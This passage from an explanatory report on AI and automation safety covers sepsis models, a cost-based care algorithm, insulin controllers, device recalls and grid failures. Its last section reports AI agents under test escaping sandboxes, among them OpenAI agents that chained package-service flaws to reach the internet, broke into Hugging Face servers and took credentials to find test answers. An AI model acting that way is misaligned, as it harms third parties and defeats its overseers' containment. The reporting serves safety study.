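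The alert level that caught 60 per cent of cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed more cases. In another test, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version on 198,494 visits to hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system without showing doctors the scores. The number of sepsis cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on which of three standard definitions they used, and the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94. Under one definition, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only the scores from before doctors ordered a common blood test for suspected sepsis. A supplier's accuracy figure therefore means little to a hospital unless the supplier also states which definition of sepsis it used and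 the cut-off time for the scores it counted.

Hospitals have been slow to switch to the second version. Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. The researchers did not try to measure whether the second version saves lives. Both versions are tiny and have the same inventory, so a safety officer has to test them to learn that one is much better. Silent running, as at Mass General Brigham, can show the difference before any patient depends on the alerts.

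### Predicting cost instead of illness

The sepsis model often failed at its task, but a model can also cause harm by doing the wrong task well. Many American hospitals and insurers use algorithms to choose patients with complex illnesses for care-management programmes, which offer extra help and closer attention. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients given the same score by one widely used algorithm of this kind.

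The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, and its users treated the prediction as a measure of need. Cost usually rises with need, but it also depends on whether patients can get to a doctor. Suppose, with invented figures, that two patients are equally ill. One lives near a clinic and has good insurance, and her care costs $10,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and his care costs $6,000. If the programme takes only patients with predicted costs above $8,000, he will get no extra help, even if the algorithm predicts both costs perfectly.

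Black patients in the United States have had less access to care, so the algorithm tended to give them lower scores at any level of illness, even without data on anyone's race. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise Black patients' share of those receiving extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* describes the algorithm as a major example of a class of tools used on more than 200 million people in the United States. That number counts everyone scored by tools in the class, not the people harmed, but it still shows how far one design decision can spread. If an algorithm is designed to predict the wrong thing, the mistake affects everyone it scores, and in the same direction, whereas a doctor's misjudgement affects that doctor's patients.

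A test of accuracy would not have exposed the problem, because the algorithm could pass by predicting costs correctly. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes looking for failures from asking whether a system is safe when it works as intended. Engineers long assumed that it was. Decades earlier, Leveson and Turner had thought the Therac-25 unusual because its accidents involved coding errors, whereas most computer-related accidents came from mistakes in what people had asked the software to do.

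A larger model would not have helped, because if it predicted costs more accurately, it would also have reproduced unequal access more accurately. People choosing an algorithm can find this kind of fault by comparing its scores with a direct measure of illness, separately for each group of patients.

### A randomised trial of automated insulin delivery

Insulin controllers act on the body without waiting for a nurse or doctor, and the evidence for them is better than for either of the tools above. In the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019, Sue Brown and colleagues published a six-month randomised trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes. They gave 112 of them a system that read a glucose monitor and adjusted the insulin pump automatically. The other 56 also had a monitor and a pump but adjusted the pump themselves.

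Among people with the automatic system, the share of time with glucose in the target range rose from 61 to 71 per cent, while the control group stayed at 59 per cent. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the benefit was 11 percentage points, or about 2.6 more hours in the target range each day. The system also slightly reduced the time people spent with dangerously low glucose, so the improvement did not come from giving everyone more insulin. Its controller was a small set of equations that predicted glucose a short time ahead, not a neural network. The neural-network controllers in the earlier pilots closely imitated algorithms of this type, but the trial's results may not apply to them.

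The trial is good evidence of benefit but weaker evidence about rare accidents. Nobody in either group had a severe episode of low glucose. When an event never occurs during a period of observation, statisticians estimate its highest plausible rate by dividing three by the length of that period. The automatic group contributed about 56 years of use, so the true rate could have been as high as one severe episode for every 19 years of use. One person in that group did develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood that follows a lack of insulin. The cause was a failure in the tubing set that carries insulin into the body, which better predictions by the controller would not have fixed.

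So a direct connection to an effector such as an insulin pump can make patients safer. For patients, the relevant comparison is with adjusting their insulin themselves, and people get tired, forget and sleep. A judgement based only on the worst the pump could do would leave out the harm that the system prevents every day.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Trials like Brown's are uncommon for AI-enabled devices. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counts at least 1,357 FDA-authorised devices that use AI, twice as many as the agency had authorised through 2022. The FDA does not require patient testing for most of them. A manufacturer can instead show that its device resembles one already on the market, even if the older device contained no AI.

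In August 2025 researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale published a study of recalls in *JAMA Health Forum*. They linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, about three per device. In 43 per cent of cases the recall came within a year of authorisation, which the researchers put at about twice the rate for all devices that the FDA authorised under similar rules. The Week's *AI surgical tools might be injuring patients* quotes their suggestion that the approval process "may overlook early performance failures of AI technologies".

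That reading is plausible, but a recall is a poor measure of harm. Companies recall devices for faults that have injured nobody, and the fault may lie in a cable or a label instead of the AI. An early recall may also mean that the company was monitoring the device closely. The study supports the narrower conclusion that a device may still have undiscovered faults after the FDA authorises it, and that hospitals should watch a new device especially carefully in its first year.

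### Surgical navigation and its disputed injuries

In the same investigation, Reuters looked closely at the TruDi Navigation System, which shows where a surgeon's instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added a machine-learning algorithm to the system in 2021. Some claims about what followed are much better established than others.

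| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The FDA received reports of 7 malfunctions and 1 injury before the AI, and at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events after it | Reuters, from FDA records | The count is a finding, but nobody has confirmed the individual reports |
| At least 10 people suffered injuries, most in cases where the system showed instruments in the wrong place | People who reported to the FDA | Unconfirmed |
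| The AI contributed to two patients' strokes | The patients, in lawsuits in Texas | Acclarent denies it, and the cases continue |
| Acclarent set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the technology | One of the lawsuits | Reuters could not verify it |
| No credible evidence links the system or its AI to any injury | Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent | The company's position |

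Reports rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, or roughly nine times as many a year. The published figures don't include the number of operations, which is needed to calculate a rate of harm. If surgeons used the system nine times as often after 2021, the risk per operation might not have changed. The FDA also cautions that it sometimes receives several reports of one incident, and that reports alone cannot establish a cause.

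Even if a wrong position on the screen did cause an injury, the AI might not have produced that position. The system already displayed the position of instruments before Acclarent added the new algorithm, which identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates a route between two points that the surgeon chooses. To determine whether the error came from the algorithm or the rest of the system, an investigator would need a log of what each component calculated during the operation. Leveson and Turner wanted every safety-critical machine to keep this kind of record.

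Complaints about other devices raise the same difficulty. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to data display problems or user confusion. Reuters found 1,401 reports on devices in the FDA's list of AI products, but only 115, or about 8 per cent, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. Hospitals therefore can't treat the total as a count of AI failures, and the 115 may leave some out because a nurse who files a report may have no way of knowing that software was at fault.

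Regulators may find it harder to settle such questions. Five current and former FDA scientists told Reuters that the agency was struggling to keep up and that one unit specialising in AI had lost about 15 of its 40 scientists since early 2025. The US health department replied that the FDA holds AI devices to the same rigorous standards as any others and is still recruiting.

### Language models that renew prescriptions

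Language models mostly affect patients through the staff who use them. They transcribe consultations, draft notes and answer doctors' questions about treatment. But in January 2026 Utah announced a pilot in which the company Doctronic lets an AI system renew prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. The pilot covers about 190 common drugs and excludes controlled painkillers, stimulants for attention disorders and injected medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the system can issue ordinary renewals without a doctor's approval.

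A model that can only renew prescriptions has less power than one that can write them, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the dose. A pharmacist also still dispenses the drug. The main danger is that the model will renew a prescription that should be stopped because the patient has become pregnant, developed kidney disease or started another drug that interacts with the first. The model has to find this out by asking the patient, so safety depends heavily on how well it asks questions.

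If doctors find no serious mistakes in the review of 250 renewals, the true error rate could still, by the same rule of three, be as high as 3 in 250, or 1.2 per cent. That would mean up to 120 serious mistakes in 10,000 later renewals. The review would catch a system that often goes wrong, but to rule out an error rate above one in a thousand, doctors would have to check about 3,000 renewals and find no serious mistakes.

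The inventory for such a system should also record what enforces the list of drugs, because a patient who tricks the model might obtain an opioid unless separate software rejects the request.

### Hazard analysis of an insulin pump

Safety engineers traditionally start with a harmful event and work backwards to the broken parts that could cause it, or start with a broken part and work forwards to its effects. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a syringe pump that delivers a drug at the wrong rate, perhaps because a valve has stuck. This method suits software less well, because software doesn't wear out. At Tyler, the turntable and the beam each followed the setting the program had given it, but the combination of settings was dangerous.

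Leveson later developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for such cases, and she and John Thomas explain it in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). Analysts using STPA treat safety as a control problem and identify which commands could be dangerous, even when no part has broken. A hospital can apply this method to an insulin pump.

**Losses**, the outcomes that the people responsible refuse to accept, come first. For the pump, they are the patient's death or injury.

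**Hazards** are system states that would lead to a loss under bad conditions. The insulin pump has two main hazards. The patient may have so much active insulin that glucose falls dangerously low, which can cause a seizure, a coma or death. Or the patient may have too little insulin for several hours, which can cause ketoacidosis.

In the **control loop**, a glucose monitor under the skin sends a reading to the controller, the controller calculates an insulin dose, the pump delivers it, and the patient's glucose changes. The controller also tracks how much insulin from earlier doses is still working. The patient can intervene by announcing a meal, ordering an extra dose or switching off the automatic mode.

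The analyst then takes each command and considers four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The controller doesn't give a command that the patient needs | It orders no insulin for hours after losing contact with the monitor | Too little insulin |
| It gives a command that causes a hazard | It orders a dose while glucose is already falling | Too much insulin |
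| It gives a command too early, too late or in the wrong order | It orders a meal dose two hours late, when the food no longer raises glucose | Too much insulin |
| It stops a command too soon or continues it too long | It keeps a raised rate running after glucose has returned to normal | Too much insulin |

The last step is to work out how each of these could happen. A patient might get an unneeded dose because the monitor was badly calibrated and reads too high, or because the controller lost its record of earlier doses when it restarted. It could also happen if the pump delivers a dose but its confirmation is lost, so the controller sends the order again. In that case, the patient gets a double dose even though every part works as designed. The engineer can prevent this by numbering each command and having the pump ignore any command it has already carried out.

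The analysis also leads to limits on dose and rate. The largest safe dose is roughly

dose = (G − 70) / S − A

where G is the lowest true glucose level that fits the monitor's reading, 70 is the lowest acceptable level in milligrams per decilitre, S is how far one unit of insulin lowers this patient's glucose, and A is the insulin still active from earlier doses. All doses here are on top of the steady background supply that the body needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the monitor shows 180 but may read 20 per cent too high, so the true level may be only 150. If S is 40 and A is half a unit, the limit is (150 − 70) / 40 − 0.5 = 1.5 units. An engineer who trusted the monitor completely would have allowed 2.25.

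A limit on each dose isn't enough, because many controllers send a command every five minutes, and twelve doses of 1.5 units would add up to 18 units in an hour. That could lower this patient's glucose by 720, several times the drop that would kill. The formula prevents this only while A is correct, and A is the controller's own record. The pump should therefore keep a separate count of what it has delivered and refuse any command that would exceed a fixed total over, say, four hours.

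A fixed total small enough to prevent every overdose would also block the doses needed for ordinary meals. A big meal may need eight units of insulin, which would lower this patient's glucose by 320 without food. One solution is to let the controller add at most two units by itself in any four hours and require the patient to confirm anything larger. Even if the true level is 150, two units lower it only to 70. The remaining danger is that a patient confirms a meal dose and then doesn't eat, which no limit in the pump can prevent.

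Patients need a different protection against too little insulin. Switching off the Therac-25's beam ended the danger, but stopping an insulin pump for long enough also injures the patient. If the controller loses contact with the monitor, the pump should sound an alarm and return to the background rate that the patient's doctor has set, rather than continue the last command or shut down.

STPA doesn't estimate how often any of this will happen, and it can miss a cause that none of the analysts thinks of. Unlike an inventory, it covers commands that a system fails to give, which makes it useful for models that act through people. For the care-management algorithm, the matching entry in the table would be a programme that offers no help to someone who needs it. To explain how that could happen, an analyst would have to examine what the score measured, and might have found that it was cost.

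## Small models and automatic control in power grids

A faulty insulin pump normally injures one patient, but a power grid connects millions of machines, so a fault in one town can disturb equipment hundreds of kilometres away within seconds. Grid companies and their customers run much of this equipment with ordinary software and simple automatic rules. Such software contributed to a huge blackout in 2003 and caused a sudden loss of demand in 2024, with no AI involved in either event.

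### Why supply must match demand every second

A grid's wires store almost no energy, so power stations have to supply what customers use at every moment. Large generators spin in step, and their speed sets the grid's frequency, the number of times the current alternates each second. The normal frequency is 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 Hz in North America. When customers draw more power than the stations produce, the missing energy comes from the generators' rotation, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When the stations produce too much, the frequency rises.

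It changes at a rate of roughly

rate = P × f / (2 × E)

where P is the gap between supply and demand, f is the normal frequency and E is the energy stored in the spinning machines. Suppose that a European grid stores 1.5 million megawatt-seconds (an invented figure) and suddenly loses 3,000 megawatts (MW), the output of two or three large nuclear reactors. The frequency would start to fall by 3,000 × 50 / (2 × 1,500,000) = 0.05 Hz per second. After ten seconds without any response, it would be about half a hertz too low. Generators disconnect themselves if the frequency moves too far from normal, because running at the wrong speed can damage them, and each one that disconnects widens the gap. Solar panels and batteries have no heavy rotating parts, so a grid that relies on them usually has a smaller E and less time to respond.

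Operators keep reserves ready to close such gaps. ENTSO-E, the association of the companies that run Europe's high-voltage grids, divides these reserves by purpose in *The Network Code on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* (2013). Containment reserves stop the frequency from moving further, restoration reserves bring it back to 50 Hz, and replacement reserves take over so that the others are ready for the next fault. Containment is automatic because nobody could react quickly enough. Operators start some of the restoration reserves by hand, and ENTSO-E's *Policy on Load-Frequency Control and Reserves* allows these up to 15 minutes to respond.

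The containment reserve must cover what ENTSO-E (2012) calls the reference incident, the worst sudden imbalance that operators plan for. In continental Europe this is 3,000 MW of lost supply or lost demand, according to *Assumptions and methodology for a probabilistic FCR dimensioning* (2025), from Italy's energy regulator, ARERA. Under a method that national regulators approved in January 2025, operators start from a minimum of 3,000 MW and simulate at least 200 years of random faults, minute by minute. If the reserve falls short more than once in 20 simulated years, they add 100 MW and run the simulation again. If the reserves are not enough in practice, automatic load shedding cuts off some customers to save the supply to the rest (ENTSO-E, *System Defence Plan*, 2022).

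### How a local fault spreads

A grid can have enough power and still fail because the lines can't carry it to where people need it. When one line goes out of service, its power immediately shifts to the remaining lines. Suppose three similar lines each carry 700 MW and have a limit of 1,000 MW. If one fails, the other two have to carry 1,050 MW each. An overloaded line heats up and sags, and it may touch a tree, or its protective equipment may disconnect it. If either happens, the last line has to carry 2,100 MW, more than twice its limit, so it disconnects too. The protective equipment has saved all three lines from damage, but the city they supply has no power.

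If the lines had been carrying 600 MW each, the remaining two would have carried 900 MW each and no more would have failed. Operators therefore try to run a grid so that it can lose any one line or power station safely. After each loss they have to adjust the flows before the next one, and they can do that only if they know a line has failed.

### The North American blackout of 2003

On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in eight US states and the Canadian province of Ontario lost power. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the blackout interrupted 61,800 MW of demand, and parts of the United States had no power for four days. Estimates of the cost to the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

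The trouble started at FirstEnergy, an Ohio power company. According to IT World Canada, its control room had a program that gave operators visual and audible warnings of events on the grid. The company's computer failures began at 14:14, and the alarm function stopped without any sign that it had. The Register (2004) reports that the investigators listed this silent failure among the direct causes of the blackout.

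Three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines failed between 15:05 and 15:57. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*, the lines had touched trees, and the operators took no action because they didn't know the lines were out. Lower-voltage lines in northern Ohio began to fail at 15:39. Another major line disconnected at 16:05:57. The failures then spread beyond the area, and within about six minutes, by 16:12, the north-eastern grid had broken into separate islands. The operators might have contained the outage by acting within about an hour of the first high-voltage line's failure.

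Like the sepsis alert, the alarm program controlled nothing directly and had an effect only through the people who relied on it. A more capable program that stopped in the same way would have left them just as badly informed. An inexpensive protection is to have the program send a signal every minute to a separate device that sounds a warning when the signals stop.

A single software fault explains only part of the blackout. In *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, argued that the causes were the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, including those responsible for keeping trees away from the wires. It did not count events such as a failed alarm or a tree touching a line as causes.

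### Data centres that disconnected together

In July 2024 automatic equipment disturbed the grid directly, and about 1,500 MW of demand suddenly disappeared from the grid around the Virginia utility Dominion. NERC's *Incident Review* traces the event to a failed lightning arrester, a device that protects a power line from surges. Automatic switches tried several times to reconnect the line in case the fault was temporary, which caused six voltage dips within 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. The grid's own protection worked correctly each time.

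Data centres have batteries and backup generators because even a very short voltage dip can interrupt their computers. Many switch to batteries during a dip and return to the grid as soon as the voltage recovers. But some also count the dips and, after a set number, typically three within a minute, move to backup power and stay there until a person reconnects them. In one incident, the third dip came about 16 seconds after the first. At that moment about 1,260 MW of demand left the grid, none of it disconnected by the utility's equipment, and it did not return for hours.

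The grid now had too much power. The frequency rose to 60.047 Hz and took about four minutes to settle, while the voltage rose to 7 per cent above its nominal level until operators brought it down. NERC did not consider either change dangerous, but it was concerned because planners had always prepared for the sudden loss of large power stations and not for the loss of so much demand at once.

A rule that counts to three isn't AI, and it could run on almost any chip. In each building it protected the computers, as its designers intended. In Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer who works on power systems for data centres, argues that similar equipment disconnected at the same time because companies had copied the same designs from one campus to the next. He isn't a neutral observer, since he wants the industry to help write the coming rules, but NERC's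 findings about the counting rule support his explanation.

A larger event of the same kind followed on 22 July 2026. PJM, which operates the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, reported that about 3,800 MW of demand disconnected after a line failed, the most it has ever experienced. Data centres using 2,970 MW disconnected first, which raised the voltage and caused others to disconnect. PJM restored the balance between supply and demand within nine minutes and reported no significant effect on reliability. Six days earlier, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for these customers. PJM expects the requirements for staying connected during a voltage dip to follow in 2027.

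### A worked example with home batteries

The data centres had different owners who happened to use similar rules. A company that manages home batteries over the internet could create the same problem with a single program. Suppose that 300,000 homes have batteries that can charge or discharge at up to 10 kilowatts (kW), and that a copy of one small controller runs each of them. If a fault makes every idle battery start charging at full power, demand rises by

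300,000 × 10 kW = 3,000,000 kW = 3,000 MW

which equals continental Europe's reference incident. Fewer batteries are needed if they are already active. A battery that switches from charging at 10 kW to discharging at 10 kW changes the balance by 20 kW, so 150,000 of them would be enough. With less powerful batteries of 5 kW each, the same swing would take 300,000.

The controller in each home could be as small as the 11 Kb network that ran an insulin pump. No compute threshold would apply to it, and an inventory for any single home would list one battery that could do little harm to the grid.

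If the batteries failed independently, the fleet would be almost harmless to the grid too. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day, about 300 would fail each day, and the number would almost never exceed 400, or 4 MW. To allow for common-mode failures, engineers often assume that a certain share of each unit's failures, called the beta factor, will affect all the units at once. With a beta factor of 1 per cent, the chance that the whole fleet fails on a given day is 0.01 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 100,000, which is about once in 270 years. If ten companies ran such fleets with unrelated software, one of the fleets would fail about every 27 years. These figures are invented, and an engineer would have little evidence from which to estimate the beta factor of a new controller.

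A bad software update is the most obvious common cause. The controllers might also all receive the same wrong price and start charging because electricity appears to be free, or lose contact with the company and switch to the same unsuitable setting. Copies of a trained controller have all learned from the same data, so they may all make the same mistake in a situation that the data didn't include. A controller that responds to frequency could do even more damage if a programmer swapped a plus and a minus sign, because the batteries would then charge whenever the frequency fell, making it fall further.

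A swing of 3,000 MW shouldn't black out continental Europe, because operators hold reserves for it. But it could use up the containment reserve, and if a large power station failed a minute later, the result might be a crisis. If most of the batteries were in one region, they could also overload the lines there even though the continent as a whole had enough reserve.

The speed of the change also matters. The same 3,000 MW spread over 15 minutes would be only 200 MW a minute, and operators could start slower reserves as it grew. Each battery could have a limit on how quickly its power changes and a random delay before it follows a new command. The company could also send every update to 1 per cent of homes first. If an update made idle batteries charge at full power, demand would rise by only 30 MW, and the company could withdraw the update before it reached other homes. As with the interlocks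 in medical devices, these limits should be separate from the controller, so that one update can't rewrite both.

Someone could also cause a common-mode failure on purpose. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first* (Lee, 2026), the head of the industrial security company Dragos calls a December 2025 attack on Poland the first major coordinated cyberattack on distributed energy, meaning small power sources spread across a grid. Cyberattacks with physical effects are still rare. A security company counted 57 worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*. However, AI could make such attacks easier to prepare.

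### Where grids use machine learning

Machine learning can forecast what a grid will need, advise the people who run it, or control equipment directly.

| Use | Example | What a mistake could do | What limits the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Predicting tomorrow's demand or the output of wind farms | Operators schedule too little power | Later forecasts and reserves |
| Advice | Predicting that a generator will soon fail | Engineers replace a good part or miss a bad one | Inspections and ordinary alarms |
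| Direct control | Deciding when a battery charges | Power flows change at once | Limits in separate equipment |

Forecasting errors can be large. On a grid with 60,000 MW of demand, an error of 2 per cent is 1,200 MW, nearly as much as the demand lost when data centres disconnected in 2024. But operators can usually see such an error developing over hours and correct it.

In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies published the guidance document *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It describes a typical arrangement in which predictive models run close to the equipment and language models are used in the company's offices. Some industrial controllers already run small trained models that detect faults or balance loads. So in industry, the model closest to the equipment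 is usually small.

That division may not last. Lee reports that early adopters are moving AI into direct control and that some are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. His company sells security to such sites, and companies exploring a technology may never adopt it.

Google's data centres are a well-known example of direct control within fixed limits. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first built a system that advised staff on how to run the cooling equipment, and in 2018 it described a version that controlled the cooling itself. Every five minutes, neural networks used readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different settings would affect energy use. The system chose the settings predicted to save the most energy without breaking its safety limits. The data centre's control system then checked those settings against its own limits before carrying them out. The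 AI system also rejected settings when its predictions were too uncertain, and staff could return to the ordinary automatic rules at any time.

DeepMind reported average energy savings of around 30 per cent, and accepted that it could have saved more with wider limits. The check by a separate control system is most worth copying, because it doesn't depend on the neural networks being right. Cooling is also easier than balancing a grid. A large building usually takes minutes to warm up, which leaves time to reject a bad setting, whereas a grid's frequency can move dangerously far in seconds.

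Investigators do not appear to have traced any major power outage to a machine-learned model. This is only weak evidence that such models are safe, because most of them have given forecasts or advice and could not directly cause an outage. A poor forecast might also contribute to a blackout without anyone identifying it as a cause. Lee warns that many industrial companies collect too little data to work out why something failed, and that AI will make failures harder to explain. If an alarm system that used machine learning stopped silently, as FirstEnergy's did, investigators might discover that it had stopped but never learn why the model failed.

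### The joint government principles

CISA and its partners, including agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, set out four principles in voluntary guidance. Operators should understand the AI they use, consider whether they need it, govern and test it properly, and build in human oversight and ways to fail safely.

The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions by itself and can invent plausible but false information. By "safety" they mean physical safety, so the warning covers deciding whether a boiler may keep running but not, for instance, drafting its maintenance schedule.

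They don't reject other kinds of machine learning, but they advise operators to prefer an established technology if it already meets the need. For systems that do use AI, several of their recommendations reduce what a mistake or an attacker can reach:

- Send data out of the control network to the AI system, so that the AI has no permanent connection back in.
- Limit direct control by AI unless a person is involved in the decision.
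- Set thresholds of performance and safety below which the equipment returns to ordinary automation or manual control.
- Test the AI on separate equipment before connecting it to anything live.
- Require suppliers to disclose where their products contain AI, and keep the power to switch it off.

The advice to involve a person is hard to follow when events move quickly. In 2024 more than 1,200 MW disconnected 16 seconds after the first dip in voltage. A containment reserve that waited for a person's approval would be useless. The agencies warn that problems with AI in direct control can escalate before operators notice them. For equipment this fast, a person has to approve the limits and settings in advance and then rely on separate automatic protection.

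The principles are hard to apply to a company with 300,000 home batteries. The agencies address owners and operators of critical infrastructure, and a battery company may not regard itself as one. It could test its controller thoroughly on a single battery, and switch it off safely when it performs badly, without considering what would happen if every copy acted at once. The agencies do mention that AI could raise the risk of cascading failure by tying actions more closely together. A grid operator could check for this risk by asking each supplier how many megawatts one update or one wrong signal could move, and how quickly.

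### Operating without the software

Returning to manual control helps only if the staff can still do it. The agencies warn that people who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, only 15 per cent of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations for more than 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

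The article doesn't give the number of respondents or their industries, so the figure may not hold for grid operators. The other 85 per cent wouldn't necessarily shut down after two days, since some might keep part of their operations going. But the result suggests that an operator should test its manual procedures before relying on them. For example, it could run one substation without the AI for three days and record which jobs fell behind and which data the staff could no longer get.

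Lee adds a commercial reason for such drills, which is that an AI supplier might go out of business and its service might disappear overnight. He therefore advises companies to record what depends on AI and to stay able to work without it.

Nobody can run 300,000 home batteries by hand, so the fallback is a simple rule stored in each battery for use when the central software fails or sends an impossible command. This rule needs to be designed as carefully as the controller it replaces. If every battery stops charging as soon as it loses contact with the company, a failed server could remove up to 3,000 MW of demand at once. A safer rule would have each battery reduce its power gradually, starting after a random delay.

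## How much protection a sandbox gives

The limits on a home battery guard against a controller that fails by accident, but a sandbox sometimes has to contain an AI agent that is looking for a way out because it can't finish its task inside. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google found that agents under test had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Some of the agents had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. In the best-documented case, the agents broke through a barrier that OpenAI had tested.

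### What a sandbox restricts

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model chooses, such as editing a presentation. The model usually runs on other machines, so a sandbox limits what the model's commands can do but doesn't confine the model's parameters.

| Restriction | How it works | What a judge should ask |
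|---|---|---|
| Network | Blocks or filters connections to other machines | Can the sandbox reach any shared service that has its own internet access? |
| Credentials | Keeps passwords and access keys out, or issues temporary ones | Do several sandboxes share a key, and what else does it open? |
| Data | Leaves out real customers' or patients' records | What harm would follow if everything inside became public? |
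| Code execution | Runs the model's programs on a disposable virtual machine | What could the model control if it got out of that machine? |

Anyone judging the danger should also ask who watches the agent, who is allowed to stop it, and how quickly they can. A written assurance that a model has no internet access isn't enough, because Anthropic gave its own models that assurance in tests where it was false. A recent record of someone trying to reach the outside from within the sandbox is better evidence. OpenAI now recommends repeating such tests continually, because several network changes that look harmless can together open a gap.

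### Why developers loosen the restrictions

The strictest sandbox is an air-gapped computer, which has no network connection, but it is awkward to work with. Programmers build most software from packages that other people have published, so a coding agent that can't download packages can't do much of a programmer's job. Other tasks require the agent to look up information on the web.

OpenAI tried to give its agents software packages without giving them internet access. It ran its own copy of a package service for the agents to download from instead of public sites. But the service needed internet access to fetch new packages, so the sandboxes were connected to a machine that was connected to the internet.

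Developers also remove safeguards to measure the most a model can do. Anthropic and OpenAI both switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests, because testers learn little about a model's skill if it refuses to attack a test network. Without these filters, a model under test can be more dangerous than the same model after release. OpenAI later found that giving agents the instructions and software used in its customers' version could make them over 100 times less likely to attack computers outside the test.

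Some testers give agents internet access. In August AISI reported that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 19 instances across 122 attempts at two of its cyber challenges. Willison (2026), in *accidental-cyberattacks*, quotes AISI as saying it provided the access deliberately. The agents targeted real people and organisations, but AISI knows of no resulting harm. Because the agents weren't in a sealed sandbox, these runs are evidence about what agents do with internet access but can't show how well a sandbox works.

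### The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software flaws. Agents that were stuck on the test looked for the answers on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They also took passwords and keys, some private data and four private code repositories. The known damage was limited. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* reports that Hugging Face had found no evidence of changes to its public models but was still checking whether the breach affected customers' data. The agents also gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's own research computers.

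OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents got past it by combining previously unknown flaws in the package service. Network controls blocked one agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then got there through the package service.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent reach the internet without permission and exchange messages with other agents through the package service. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, and they advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken over the package service, and they closed the routes they knew of. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again by a new route. Nobody at OpenAI connected its agents with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had announced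 the breach.

OpenAI has monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate comes from running the current monitors on a known incident, which is easier to catch than an unfamiliar one.

Hard tasks led the agents to reach outside their sandboxes. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions when OpenAI let them reason for longer.

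An unreleased research model drove the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, although OpenAI describes the two as comparable in scale. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. This wasn't a controlled comparison, but an assessor who knew only the models' sizes would have had no reason to worry more about one than the other.

OpenAI concluded that it needs several independent controls for each purpose. Three independent controls that each fail 1 per cent of the time will all fail at once one time in a million. If 10 per cent of each control's failures come from a cause that disables all three (a beta factor of 10 per cent), that rises to about one time in a thousand. OpenAI's package service was a shared weakness because it gave the agents a way to the internet, a place to leave messages and a password that many sandboxes had in common.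 An agent that searches for shared weaknesses will also find them more often than it would by chance.

### Tests with a connection left open

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes breaches of three organisations. A later search found a fourth incident, from January 2026. All four happened in hacking exercises built by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

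Meta reported a similar breach. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* cites Meta's explanation that Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access and that the model had not escaped from a sandbox.

| Model | What it reached | Known damage |
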